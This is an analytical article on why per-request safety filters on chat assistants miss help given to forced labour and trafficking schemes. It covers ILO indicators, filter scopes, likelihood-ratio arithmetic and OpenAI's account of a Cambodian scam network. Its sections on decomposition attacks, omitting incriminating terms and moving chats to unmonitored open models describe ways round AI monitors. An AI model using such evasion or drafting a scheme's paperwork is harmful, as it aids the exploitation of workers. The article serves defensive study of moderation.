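# Why per-request content filters miss assistance to forced labour schemes

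## Forced labour, the office work behind it, and how request filters read text

Forced labour is work that one person makes another do by threat. People who run it on any scale also advertise jobs, translate contracts, book travel, keep accounts of what each worker owes and put up dormitory rules. Large language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, are good at the writing this involves. The companies that offer them place automatic filters between user and model to stop requests for help with crimes, and the simplest filters judge each request by its words alone. One argument against such filters is that they will miss help to a forced labour scheme, because the scheme's job advertisement or debt ledger reads like an ordinary employer's, whereas a request for a torture scene can be recognised by its vocabulary. Testing this argument requires knowing what forced labour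 is in law, what paperwork it needs and what information a filter takes in.

### Two legal definitions

The standard definition of forced labour dates from 1930. Article 2 of Convention 29 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, defines it as all work or service "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" that the person has not offered voluntarily. Both conditions must be met, so hard work at miserable pay is not forced labour if the worker is free to leave. The National Law Review notes that the European Union's guidelines for its new ban on products made with forced labour still use this definition.

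The UN Global Compact, the United Nations' initiative for responsible business, interprets the word "penalty" broadly. It includes violence and imprisonment, as well as psychological coercion, threats to a worker's family and threats to report a worker without papers to the authorities. An employer can also impose a penalty from a desk, by withholding identity documents or by withholding wages so that the worker stays in the hope of being paid.

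Trafficking in persons is a separate offence with a definition of its own, in Article 3 of the UN's Palermo Protocol, which the Centre for International Law's *Protocol to Prevent, Suppress and Punish Trafficking in Persons* (2000) reproduces. OSCE's *New Frontiers* (2024), a policy brief on generative AI and trafficking by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and the Bali Process, an Asia-Pacific forum against people smuggling, splits the definition into its elements:

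- an act: recruiting, transporting, transferring, harbouring or receiving a person;
- a means: force or the threat of it, abduction, fraud, deception, abuse of power or of a position of vulnerability, or payment to someone who controls the victim;
- a purpose: exploitation, which includes forced labour, sexual exploitation, slavery and the removal of organs.

For an adult victim a prosecutor needs all of them. For anyone under eighteen the act and the purpose are enough.

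Forced labour and trafficking overlap, but either can occur without the other. Someone who took an honest job may be in forced labour if their employer later locked the gates, even though nobody trafficked them there. A recruiter who uses a false offer to lure a graduate to a scam compound has committed trafficking before the graduate does any work, because the Protocol requires a purpose of exploitation but does not require that the exploitation take place. A scam compound is a guarded site where managers make workers defraud people online. Trafficking can be hard to spot in text because recruiting and transporting people are lawful trades. They become an offence only through the means and the purpose, and neither has to appear in the paperwork.

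### The eleven indicators

Inspectors seldom catch an employer threatening someone, so the ILO drew up a list of eleven observable signs, or indicators, that should make them look closer. Foley & Lardner's *Leveraging the International Labor Organization's Forced-Labor Indicators to Eradicate Forced Labor*, a law firm's guide for importers, lists them all. An indicator raises the probability of forced labour but does not prove it. The right-hand column below adds the kind of office record in which each indicator might leave a trace.

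| Indicator | What it means | Record that may carry a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of vulnerability | Exploiting a weak position, such as irregular migration status | Personnel and visa files |
| Deception | False promises about the job, or a contract that changes after arrival | Advertisements, contracts |
| Restriction of movement | Locking workers in, or posting guards to stop them leaving | Site rules, gate logs |
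| Isolation | Cutting workers off from family, neighbours or help | House rules |
| Physical and sexual violence | Assaulting workers to make them comply | Seldom any |
| Intimidation and threats | Threatening workers or their families, for instance with deportation | Messages, notices |
| Retention of identity documents | Holding passports or permits where workers cannot reach them | Document registers |
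| Withholding of wages | Keeping back pay so that workers cannot afford to go | Payroll |
| Debt bondage | Making workers labour to pay off a debt that the employer controls | Loan ledgers, fee schedules |
| Abusive working and living conditions | Dangerous or degrading conditions that workers cannot realistically leave | Housing records |
| Excessive overtime | Extreme hours, with penalties for anyone who refuses them | Rosters, timesheets |

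Almost every one of these resembles something innocent. Sedex's *Understanding the indicators of forced labour*, guidance from a membership body for responsible supply chains, notes that the ILO accepts reasonable limits on movement where safety and security at a worksite require them. A factory with locked gates may be protecting its stock. In Sedex's example of an unreasonable limit, workers can leave during a shift only if one of three supervisors agrees to unlock the gate, and the supervisors can refuse. Both factories might have the same written rule but differ in how they respond when a worker asks to leave.

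In 2025 the ILO made the first major revision to its guidance since 2012. According to Intertek's *The ILO's 2025 Forced Labour Indicator Update*, a commentary from an auditing company, the eleven headings stayed the same but the explanations under them changed. The guidance now explicitly lists unfair deductions, falsified records and escalating recruitment fees as signs of forced labour, and it counts contract changes and unclear terms long after recruitment as deception. The revision therefore gives more weight to the kind of text that a clerk, or a language model working for a clerk, would write.

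Investigators who work with the list use more than one document. Foley & Lardner report that US Customs and Border Protection often cites the indicators when it orders ports to hold goods it suspects were made with forced labour. *Forced Labor*, an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office, describes how customs analysts build such a case from embassy reporting, Labor Department research and information from charities. They need only reasonable suspicion to hold a shipment, but a formal finding requires conclusive proof.

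### How many people

The latest global estimate of modern slavery is for 2021. Walk Free, a human rights group, produced it with the ILO and the International Organization for Migration, and UN News' *50 million people in modern slavery* (2022) announced it in September 2022. Walk Free's *Global findings* puts the total at 49.6 million people on any given day, including those in forced marriage. Forced labour alone accounts for 27.6 million, a figure that the European Commission's *EU Commission launches portal and guidelines* (2026) still used in June 2026.

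TRT World's *Modern slavery on the rise, enabled by 'unfit' Western laws* reports the ILO's breakdown of forced labour. States impose 14%, commercial sexual exploitation accounts for 23%, and the remaining 63% occurs in other private business, including farms, factories, building sites, fishing boats and private homes. About 3.3 million of the victims are children. Over half of all forced labour takes place in upper-middle-income or high-income countries, where employers routinely keep books and issue contracts.

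The 63% matters most for office software. It comes to 17.3 million people, a figure Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) still cited in November 2026, together with an ILO estimate of $63.9 billion a year in illegal profits. That is roughly $3,700 per worker per year. Profits of that size give operators a reason to keep administration cheap, and a subscription to a chat assistant costs very little.

### What paperwork a scheme needs

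A scheme that recruits abroad, moves people across a border and puts them to work on a closed site needs several documents at the recruitment stage. These include job advertisements, a company profile, replies to applicants and an offer letter, usually in the applicants' language rather than the recruiter's. The OSCE brief predicts that generative AI will help most at this stage. A chat assistant can translate into idiomatic local language and write advertisements in a profession's jargon, which helps the recruiter reach educated applicants. The brief also describes whole websites and invented employees who vouch for the employer online. Communities that speak less common languages used to have some accidental protection because few traffickers could write to them. According to the brief, they are losing that protection.

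Transporting workers requires itineraries, visa applications, letters of invitation and an invoice for the recruitment fee. An honest agency that places nurses or farm hands produces the same documents. Some schemes also forge passports or certificates, and the OSCE brief lists image generators among the tools for this. A request to forge a passport is recognisably criminal, but a request for a letter of invitation or an invoice is not.

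Once the workers have arrived, managers need house rules, shift rosters, a register of who has handed in which document, and notices about telephones, visitors and fines, again in translation. The text at this stage comes closer to naming the offence than at any other. The OSCE brief predicts that outright threats will be hard to produce with commercial AI models, because their safety systems catch statements of threat. A curfew notice is easier to produce, because hostels, ships and mining camps all have them.

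Employers who hold workers in debt bondage track the debt through payroll. Somebody has to record wages, subtract rent, food, transport and the recruitment fee, add interest, and carry the balance forward to the next month. For a language model, this task is arithmetic and a table. A careful reader might become suspicious if the deductions always exceeded the pay, but would need several months of figures to see that pattern, and would also need to know whether the worker is free to leave with the debt unpaid.

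In scam compounds, the forced work itself consists of writing messages. OSCE notes that managers with translation software no longer need to recruit people who speak particular languages, which widens the pool of possible victims. It also raises the possibility that automated scamming could, in the longer run, reduce overall demand for trafficked workers.

It is hard to tell from the brief how much of this was happening in 2024. The brief reports that there had been very little research on traffickers' use of generative AI, and it describes AI in scam centres as a situational tool that only some scammers used. Most of its account is a forecast based on related crimes. The paperwork doesn't require AI, since a bilingual clerk has always been able to do it, but a model can do it for less money, in more languages, and without anyone in the office having to be told about the scheme.

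### How a filter decides

To build a filter, a developer's staff first write a policy setting out what users may not do. To make the policy usable by a machine that has to sort millions of messages, they divide it into categories, such as violent crime, sexual content or self-harm, and define each one with examples of what it does and does not cover. They then either train a classifier (a model that only sorts) on thousands of labelled examples or give the written definitions to a general language model to apply. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models released in October 2025, works in the second way, with whoever runs it supplying the policy along with the text to be classified.

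The classifier takes a text *x* and returns a score *s*(*x*) for each category, commonly a number between 0 and 1. For example, Llama Guard, a family of filter models from Meta, outputs the word "safe" or "unsafe", and follows "unsafe" with the codes of the categories that apply. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as its first word.

The operator chooses a threshold *t*. If *s*(*x*) is at least *t*, the filter acts; otherwise, the text goes through. The filter usually blocks the request or replaces the answer with a refusal, though an operator may prefer to log the case for a human reviewer. Many services check both the user's prompt before the model answers and the answer before the user gets it. The model's training to refuse harmful requests is a separate safeguard that operates with or without a filter.

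A lower threshold raises recall, the share of harmful cases the filter flags. It also raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. When a crime is rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service gets a million requests for employment paperwork in a month and that 100 of them come from forced labour schemes. A filter with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 80 of the 100, along with about 10,000 requests from honest employers. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. An operator who blocked every flagged request would soon get many complaints from employers and would raise the threshold.

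The score in the formula depends only on *x*, so the same words get the same score whoever sends them. The filter can therefore use only the information its operator puts into *x*.

### Request, conversation, account, several accounts

A per-request filter checks one prompt or one answer at a time. If a user asked for a debt ledger and five minutes later asked for the translation of a house rule, the filter would assess the translation without taking the ledger into account.

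A conversation-level filter receives the whole current chat. Many current filters work at this scope, and criticism that assumes otherwise is out of date. Llama Guard takes earlier turns as context, although its standard instructions call for a verdict on the last message only. The gpt-oss-safeguard models can classify a full chat as one item. If a user drafts the advertisement, the fee schedule and the curfew notice in one chat, a filter of this type receives all three, but it no longer has them once the user opens a new chat. Businesses that use a model through a programming interface have more control over what the filter receives, because with many such interfaces their own software sends the earlier turns with each request and can leave them out.

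Account-level monitoring collects a user's activity across many conversations, so a recruitment drive in March and payroll deductions in June can appear together. A system or an analyst usually reviews this history long after the user has received the answers, and may then suspend the account.

Cross-account monitoring looks for patterns that several accounts share. A scheme's recruiter, site manager and bookkeeper may well have separate accounts, each with a plausible job. The signs that connect these accounts, such as a shared payment card or the same odd company name in all three, are mostly outside the text.

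Even the widest of these scopes covers only one company. The OSCE brief observes that a trafficker can copy a conversation with a potential victim from one model to another, and that capable open models run on a good laptop, where no provider monitors their use.

### Where the rules put trafficking, and where they put gore

Developers' published rules forbid all this, though few give forced labour its own heading. Developers revise these rules often, so the dates matter. Meta's 2024 acceptable use policy for its Llama 3 models groups human trafficking, exploitation and sexual violence as one item in a list of illegal activities, and violence and terrorism as another. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 are more general. They prohibit illicit activities, goods and services, which covers trafficking, and have separate entries for violence and for threats and intimidation.

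OpenAI handles graphic description separately. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI told them to avoid extreme gore except where the context makes it appropriate, as in fiction, history or news. The company's moderation tool for developers also returns one score for graphic violence, defined by what the text depicts, and another for illicit conduct, defined by whether the text gives advice or instructions for committing it. A torture scene would register on the graphic-violence score because of its wording, but a payroll table with ruinous deductions would have to register on the illicit-conduct score, and the table contains no instructions for illicit conduct.

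Two published hazard taxonomies, lists of harms against which developers test or filter their models, have no category for forced labour or graphic violence. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, had twelve categories in its first full version of December 2024. The model card for Llama Guard 3, also from 2024, has fourteen, most of them the same. The Llama Guard 3 card gives sex trafficking as an example under sex-related crimes, but a forced labour scheme on a farm or a building site has to go under one of the broad headings for violent or non-violent crime. The crime categories in both lists cover answers that enable, encourage or endorse a crime, which a novelist's torture scene ordinarily does not do, however bloody its language.

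A filter that misses a forced labour ledger may also let a torture scene through, but for a different reason. Gore is easy to recognise from its words, but some filters have no rule against it and allow it by design. The written rules clearly cover operational assistance to a trafficker, which is hard to recognise from the text the filter receives.

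## The argument from context, accumulation and intent

Set out in steps, the argument against per-request filters runs like this:

1. Context: the same document can serve an honest employer and a captor, and the facts that separate the two lie outside the document.
2. Accumulation: a scheme needs many documents, and no single one of them brings about the harm.
3. Intent: recruiting people is a crime only if it has a certain purpose, and someone who asks for a document doesn't have to state a purpose.
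4. Scope: a per-request filter receives one text and nothing else.
5. Therefore a per-request filter cannot tell a captor's requests from an honest employer's, and will either pass both or block both.

The argument usually comes with the contrast to torture scenes, whose vocabulary supposedly gives them away.

As it stands, the conclusion is too strong. It would follow if captors and honest employers sent exactly the same texts equally often, and they surely don't. What matters is how far apart the two sets of texts are. The likelihood ratio of a text is the number of times more often it comes from a scheme than from an honest employer, relative to how much each of them writes. Let L be the largest likelihood ratio of any text the filter might receive. Whichever texts the filter flags, a scheme's requests can fall among them at most L times as often as honest requests do, so

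recall ≤ L × false-positive rate.

If L is 1, the filter does no better than flagging requests at random. If L is 20 and the operator accepts flagging one honest request in a thousand, the filter catches at most 2% of the scheme's requests. A better classifier could not exceed this limit, because it comes from the texts and holds for any model that reads them one at a time. Context, accumulation and intent are best read as reasons to think L is small for office paperwork.

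### Context

A per-request filter will give the same score to a credit union's request to calculate loan interest and to a request from a captor who holds workers in debt bondage, because the two lenders can keep identical ledgers. Each ledger lists the borrower's name, opening balance, monthly payment, interest and balance carried forward, and a language model will calculate the same figures from either. The ledgers don't record what happens when a borrower stops paying. The credit union sends letters and perhaps a court summons, and the borrower can meanwhile work wherever she likes, while a guard at the gate stops the bonded worker from leaving.

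Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, use two identical chat messages to show why context matters. An adult stranger writes "don't tell your mum about our chats" to a thirteen-year-old, and the child's older sibling writes the same words about a surprise present. Only the sender, the recipient and the rest of the conversation show that the stranger is isolating the child and the sibling isn't. Sabadin and colleagues had to invent this pair because they knew of no public test set with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams in any language. The premise about context is therefore supported by a convincing example but, for crimes of this kind, very little measurement.

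A per-request filter cannot find a decisive fact that is missing from the text, but better training might help when the fact is there and the filter judges by vocabulary instead. Sabadin and colleagues measured this second problem by giving five open systems, from a keyword list to two current multilingual filter models, harmful statements and harmless look-alikes from public test suites in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated harmful from harmless statements less reliably than an individual native speaker did. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, which a recruiter sending Indian workers to the Gulf might well use.

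Two of the three authors work for a safety vendor, which has a commercial interest in the diagnosis. The test suites also cover hate speech rather than labour abuse. Still, if filters miss a distinction that native speakers can make from the sentence alone, they are unlikely to do well with a curfew notice, which native speakers would also struggle to judge.

### Accumulation

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formal definition of what they call a decomposition attack, in which a user breaks a harmful goal into harmless-looking pieces. Write h for the harmful aim and q₁, …, qₖ for the user's requests. Then

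q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i from 1 to k.

The symbol ⊨ means "can accomplish" here. The requests can accomplish the aim together, and none of them can do so alone.

The condition on single requests fits forced labour well, since a curfew notice by itself confines nobody. The condition on the whole set fits badly. Someone could collect every advertisement, fee schedule and ledger that a scheme ever produced, and nobody would be in forced labour until there was also a locked gate, a passport in the manager's drawer or a threat. Call these outside facts Z, and let Z′ be the circumstances of an honest employer who happens to have the same files. For forced labour, the definition should read

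{q₁, …, qₖ} ∪ Z ⊨ h, but {q₁, …, qₖ} ∪ Z′ ⊭ h.

So a complete history of someone's requests does not remove the problem of context. It helps to the extent that few honest employers would make all of the same requests, and how few would do so is an empirical question.

The definition also assumes that the user splits the goal on purpose to get past a monitor. People who run a labour scheme don't need to do this, because offices have always produced documents one at a time, often weeks apart. A monitor that looks for signs of evasion might therefore find none in their requests.

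The timing of the harm also differs. In Pramod and colleagues' main example, an AI agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor that flagged the conversation between messages 14 and 68 could still stop the theft. Forced labour has no such final step inside the chat, and the workers may already have been locked in when their manager first opened a chat assistant.

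Deliberately splitting a harmful task into steps does at least show how much a filter misses by reading one step at a time. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents that operate computers, reports that none of the filter models tested flagged more than 5% of opening steps, and the best flagged 27% when given all the steps together.

### Intent

The purpose that turns recruitment into trafficking may not appear in the paperwork, and the deception may not appear there either. For example, an offer letter for a customer-service job abroad may promise a salary and a free room. Those promises are lies only if the job turns out to be something else, which a filter can't check from the letter.

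Some people do state their purpose. A manager might ask for house rules that will stop workers leaving before they have paid off their debts. A competent filter should catch that stated purpose, but the manager can then ask again and leave it out.

People who build filters still try to take account of purpose. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open filter model, includes a sample policy that classes war reporting, violence in thrillers and "authorized" penetration testing (trying to break into a computer system with its owner's permission) as harmless. A filter can often recognise a thriller from the text, but permission depends on an agreement between two companies that the filter can't see, so it has to rely on what the user says. It would have to rely on the user in the same way for a claim that workers had signed up freely.

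The person typing may also be innocent. A bookkeeper in another city could keep the ledger for months believing she was administering staff loans. Even a filter that could detect her intentions would find no intent to exploit anyone, because only the people who hired her have that intent.

### Does torture differ?

The contrast with torture is between a violent scene and a piece of office work, so both the subject and the purpose of the text change. The table separates the two.

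| | Depiction | Operational assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Torture | An interrogation scene in a novel; a survivor's testimony | A guard rota for a secret prison; a letter hiring a doctor to pass detainees fit for questioning |
| Slavery or forced labour | A flogging in a novel about a plantation; a news report on beatings in a scam compound | A recruitment fee schedule; a curfew notice; a payroll ledger |

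Depictions of torture and forced labour use much the same vocabulary, so a filter that detects an interrogation scene from the blood and screaming will also detect a flogging. Assistance with the two is also alike, since a prison's guard rota and a dormitory's are both lists of names and hours. Torture, too, depends on facts that a rota need not show. The 1984 UN Convention against Torture defines the crime partly by the torturer's purpose, such as obtaining a confession, and by the involvement of a public official.

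So the topic makes little difference. Whether a request is for help depicting an abuse or committing it matters more, though there are exceptions on both sides. Someone who asks how to hurt a prisoner without leaving marks wants help committing abuse but has to name the harm to get it. A short story about domestic servitude may contain nothing worse than a maid asking for her passport while her employer changes the subject.

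A more accurate test is whether the text has to name the harm to serve its purpose. Most depictions do, because the reader has to know what is happening. Assistance does when the user wants to know how to carry out the abuse, but usually doesn't when the user wants help with the administration around it. The contrast between forced labour and torture is still partly right, because forced labour is a business that needs administration, while torture can be carried out without any. A larger share of the help that a forced labour scheme could use is therefore likely to look innocent.

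Answers that endorse abuse can also be calm in tone. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) put 1,124 questions about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to four chat models. They found some of the clearest failures under Article 4, which bans slavery, and Article 5, which bans torture. When asked whether a state should accept a death-row prisoner who volunteers for medical experiments, ChatGPT said yes and appealed to the prisoner's autonomy, although international law gives consent no force in that case.

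The questions on Article 23, the right to work, were more administrative. When Raad and colleagues asked the models to simulate a system for allocating labour by productivity, the answers resembled dispatch software that assigned workers by score, with no reference to free choice or equal pay. Raad and colleagues wrote the questions to stress the models, so the models' failure rates do not represent ordinary use. The examples do show that a text can contain approval of an abuse, or a design for one, without a single violent word, whether the abuse is torture or slavery.

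### How far filters go by words

The claim that torture scenes are easy to recognise assumes that filters react to vocabulary. A good deal of evidence supports this assumption, some of it about separate filters and some about the refusals that developers train into the chat model itself.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured refusals in eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters. They took 130 harmful prompts that all eight had answered and added one unrelated word, such as a weapon's name, to the end of each. Refusals rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. They used one model and a larger set of 321 prompts to check whether the added word had simply caused confusion. They asked the model in a fresh chat which word did not belong, and kept only the prompts where it named the right word more than nine times in ten. With the word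 at the end, 267 prompts passed, and refusals on those still rose by 33 points.

They also tested the reverse case, harmless prompts that the models were refusing. Swapping one carefully chosen word for a synonym cut refusals by 3 to 28 points, while swapping an unimportant word changed almost nothing. All of these results concern models declining to answer, so they aren't direct evidence about the separate classifiers that score text for violence.

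Those classifiers have a similar weakness. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that one filter model's verdicts changed with wording rather than intent. *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces another filter model, traces many of that model's false alarms to figurative language such as "punish" and "burn it down". It adds that a notable portion of the supposed false alarms were defensible, because the prompts discussed topics such as covert poisoning but the benchmark had marked them safe. Some apparent word-matching errors are therefore disagreements about which prompts should count as safe.

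Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, ran 3,121 Wikipedia pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a tool for developers. OpenAI describes neutral depictions of violence in context as acceptable. In the summer of 2025 the endpoint flagged 2.4% of the pages, 81.5% of them for violence. The flagged pages included an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, and one on human rights violations in Turkmenistan. But over 97% of the pages passed, in a collection that covered policing, the death penalty and the persecution of the Uyghurs. A classifier that reacted to violent words alone would have flagged far more.

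An earlier version of the endpoint flagged fiction much more often. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) tested it on 81 real scripts from popular American television series, and it flagged 69% of them, many for violence. It flagged half of the scripts from shows rated suitable for children with parental guidance. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote scripts from plot summaries, it flagged about 18%. OpenAI has since replaced that version, so these figures don't describe the current endpoint, but they show that a violence classifier can flag drama that broadcasters consider ordinary.

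The harm that filters do to legitimate work is clearest with testimony. Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, asked two small Llama models to list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived shootings or other violence. They found that the models' guardrails erased substantial parts of what the men had said. A charity that used such a model to sort statements from people who had escaped a scam compound could expect similar omissions, because those statements describe beatings.

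Some filters flag vivid violence because their rules require it. The sample policy in *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training filters, lists vivid descriptions of violence under the same heading as help with planning it, but allows discussion of historical events. A filter that blocked a graphic torture scene under this policy would be working as intended.

Together, the studies support the part of the contrast about depictions, since violent words do raise the chance of a flag, often more than they should. They support the part about forced labour only indirectly, because they measured reactions to words that are present, and a captor's ledger contains none of those words. Filters that rely this heavily on vocabulary would probably do poorly on a text without any telling words, but studies of Wikipedia pages and television scripts can't confirm that.

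### Documents that are wrong in themselves

The best objection to the argument is that some documents can be judged without context. Suppose a user asks for a contract term that lets the employer keep a worker's passport until the contract ends. Holding workers' identity documents is one of the ILO's indicators of forced labour, and the ILO's Domestic Workers Convention of 2011 entitles domestic workers to keep theirs. Whatever the employer intends, the term takes away a document the worker has good reason to keep. The same is true of a clause that forbids anyone to resign while in debt, a list of fines for talking to outsiders, and a letter that threatens a worker with the immigration police.

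This objection is stronger than it may first seem because it changes what the filter has to find. The filter only has to recognise a passport clause, whereas detecting a forced labour scheme from one document means inferring something rare from weak evidence. The clause itself may be weak evidence of forced labour, since an employer who holds nobody captive might also ask for one, perhaps believing that keeping passports in the office safe is a service to the staff. That hardly matters if the aim is to avoid drafting the clause. A well-meaning employer who is refused loses a term that should not have been in the contract. The rarity of forced labour makes most flags for it wrong, but it is much less of a problem when the filter is looking for the clause.

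The task also looks technically feasible. Raad and colleagues gave another language model, GPT-4o-mini, single answers from their study with a short instruction to judge them by human rights standards. It found 88% to 90% of the answers that their annotators had marked as contrary to those standards, and about a fifth of its flags were wrong. They had removed the borderline cases, which makes the result look better. Even so, most of the failing answers sounded reasonable and contained no alarming words, and a general model could still find the fault once it was told what to judge, because the fault was in the text.

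Context still matters, however, because people with different purposes may need the same text. A site manager may want the passport clause translated into Nepali for new arrivals, and a caseworker at a charity may want it translated into English for a complaint. Both paste in the same contract, and the direction of translation is only a hint about who is asking. A filter strict enough to stop the manager every time would often stop the caseworker too.

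Operators can also leave out the incriminating term. A manager can collect passports on the first evening and say that the police need to register them. The only record is then a list of document numbers like the one any hotel keeps. An ordinary safety notice can state that a supervisor must unlock the gate without mentioning that the supervisor will refuse to do so.

The objection therefore holds for only part of the problem. A per-request filter with a suitable rule could catch some contracts and some of the notices and letters that managers write once workers are on site. It would catch little at the recruitment stage, where letters have to hide what the job is to attract anyone. It would catch almost none of the travel paperwork and none of the arithmetic in an ordinary ledger. The share of a scheme's requests that falls into each group is unknown, but if the operator is careful, the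 share that reveals the scheme may be close to zero.

The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than it began with. A per-request filter will miss documents that an honest employer could also have written, though it can catch documents whose own terms wrong the worker.

### A worked example

The narrower conclusion does not establish how much an analyst would gain by reading several ordinary documents together. All figures in the following example are invented. An account on a chat service asks for five documents over several months, and each document has its own likelihood ratio.

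| Document | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Advertisement for unskilled work abroad at unusually high pay | 3 |
| Schedule of travel and recruitment costs that workers must repay | 5 |
| Register of passports held in the site office | 5 |
| Notice of a curfew and a ban on visitors | 4 |
| Payroll in which deductions exceed wages month after month | 20 |

Suppose that, among accounts that ask for employment paperwork, one belongs to a forced labour scheme for every 100,000 that don't. The prior odds are then 1 to 100,000. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a new piece of evidence:

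new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The payroll is the strongest sign of a forced labour scheme among the five documents. By itself, it raises the odds to 20 to 100,000, a probability of about 0.02%. A filter that blocked every such payroll would stop about 5,000 honest employers for each scheme it caught.

If an analyst has all five documents and the signs are independent, the ratios multiply to 3 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 20 = 6,000. Independence here means that, among schemes and among honest employers, having one document makes none of the others more or less likely. The odds become 6,000 to 100,000, or 0.06, and the probability is 0.06 ÷ 1.06, about 5.7%, nearly 300 times the figure for the payroll alone. That would justify having a person look at the account, but it would be a poor reason to close it, since there would still be about seventeen honest employers for every scheme.

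If a worker's sister reports the company to a hotline, and such a report is 100 times more common for schemes than for honest employers, the odds rise to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. The report would not be enough without the documents, because applying a ratio of 100 to the prior odds alone gives a probability of only 0.1%.

The assumption of independence carries a lot of this, and it is probably false. An honest fish-processing plant on a remote coast may pay for workers' flights and recover the cost from their wages. Because it houses them on site, it may also keep their passports in a safe and set a curfew. All three documents then reflect one fact, that the plant employs migrants who live where they work. Once an analyst knows about the repayment schedule, the other two are less of a surprise, even from an honest employer. The correct calculation takes each ratio given the documents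 already on the table:

L(d₁, …, d₅) = L(d₁) × L(d₂ | d₁) × … × L(d₅ | d₁, …, d₄).

Here d₁ to d₅ are the five documents, and L(d₂ | d₁) is the likelihood ratio of the second among employers who already have the first. If the passport register, given the advertisement and the repayment schedule, has a ratio of 1.5 instead of 5, and the curfew notice has a ratio of 1.2 instead of 4, the combined ratio falls from 6,000 to 540.

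| Evidence | Combined ratio | Probability of a scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll alone | 20 | 0.02% |
| Five documents, overlapping | 540 | 0.5% |
| Five documents, independent | 6,000 | 5.7% |
| Five overlapping documents and the tip | 54,000 | 35% |
| Five independent documents and the tip | 600,000 | 86% |

An analyst who multiplied as though the documents were independent would think the case about ten times stronger than it was. At the extreme, if the other four documents add nothing once the payroll is known, the whole file is no stronger evidence than the payroll alone. Correlation can also make multiplication understate the evidence. If honest employers who recover travel costs hardly ever keep passports, finding both in one account is stronger evidence than 5 × 5. Nobody can tell whether multiplying overstates or understates the case without data on what honest employers of migrant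 workers write.

The tip needs the same scrutiny. A tip from the worker's sister rests on information the documents don't contain, but if it comes from a payroll company that noticed the same deductions, the analyst is counting the same payroll evidence twice.

A longer record can also help clear an employer. Suppose the same account asks for final pay statements for workers who resigned while they still owed money, and that such requests are ten times more common among honest employers than among schemes. If the five documents are independent and there is no tip, the probability that the account belongs to a scheme falls from 5.7% to about 0.6%. A filter that received only the payroll could not have taken those requests into account.

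## Investigations by AI companies and anti-trafficking bodies

On 31 July 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described a real case similar to that invented account. It involved a network of accounts that ran online scams. Some of the users also advertised jobs, kept records of what workers owed and translated conversations about expired visas. OpenAI had published scam cases before, but this time it raised forced labour directly.

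### The Poipet network

OpenAI concluded that the accounts very likely originated in Cambodia, and that the users were probably in or around Poipet, a city that news reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, also traces the activity to Poipet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's findings, names the coastal province of Preah Sihanouk instead. OpenAI may have revised its page since then. OpenAI doesn't explain how it located the accounts, so outsiders can't determine which location is correct.

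Most of the activity was fraud. Users invented dating profiles and steered the people they met towards fake investments in cryptocurrency and gold. Others posed as gambling platforms offering bonuses, or as police officers collecting fines. They translated messages for WhatsApp and Telegram and generated images of forged passports and legal notices. Based on the scammers' conversations, OpenAI thinks the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, though it couldn't verify the losses.

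A smaller group of users did the office work. The table ranks their activity by how much each item would reveal on its own. OpenAI published descriptions and a few images but not the prompts, so the ranking is based on the most ordinary wording that fits each description.

| Material | What it would reveal alone |
|---|---|
| Internal announcements and messages translated between staff | Almost nothing, since any firm with staff from several countries needs them |
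| Records of salary deductions and loan repayments | Little, since honest employers also lend money to staff and recover it from wages |
| Translated discussions of work permits and visa overstays | Some weakness in a worker's position, though a personnel office or a lawyer might discuss the same thing |
| Records of disciplinary fines and employee debts | A harsh employer, and perhaps debt bondage if the debt keeps growing |
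| Advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet, with flights, housing, meals, visas and work permits | A probable scam compound, to a reader who knows the city's reputation |
| References to apparent detention and escape attempts | That somebody may be a captive, but not who is typing |

The advertisement looks suspicious largely because it names Poipet. Without that name, a hotel that recruits abroad could offer the same package. The Record also reports that the advertisements targeted people in India, which makes the flights and visas even less unusual.

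The conversations about detention and escape are the most revealing, and a semantic filter could have flagged them. OpenAI doesn't say who wrote them, so the user might have been a guard reporting a breakout or a captive planning one. OpenAI also cautions that the conversations don't establish any particular person's circumstances. They would be poor grounds for a refusal, because refusing could deny help to someone trying to escape from a locked building.

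The case is consistent with the argument against per-request filters but doesn't prove that any filter failed. OpenAI began its inquiry after a lead from WhatsApp. It doesn't say whether its own systems had already flagged some of the accounts, or which requests its filters blocked and which they passed. Some requests succeeded, because OpenAI reproduces job advertisements and a fake trading screen that the users generated. But the users also generated forged passports, and a plain request for a forged passport is recognisable as criminal without further context. If such requests got through, missing context can't fully explain what the filters passed. The users may have disguised what they wanted, or the checks on images may have been weak.

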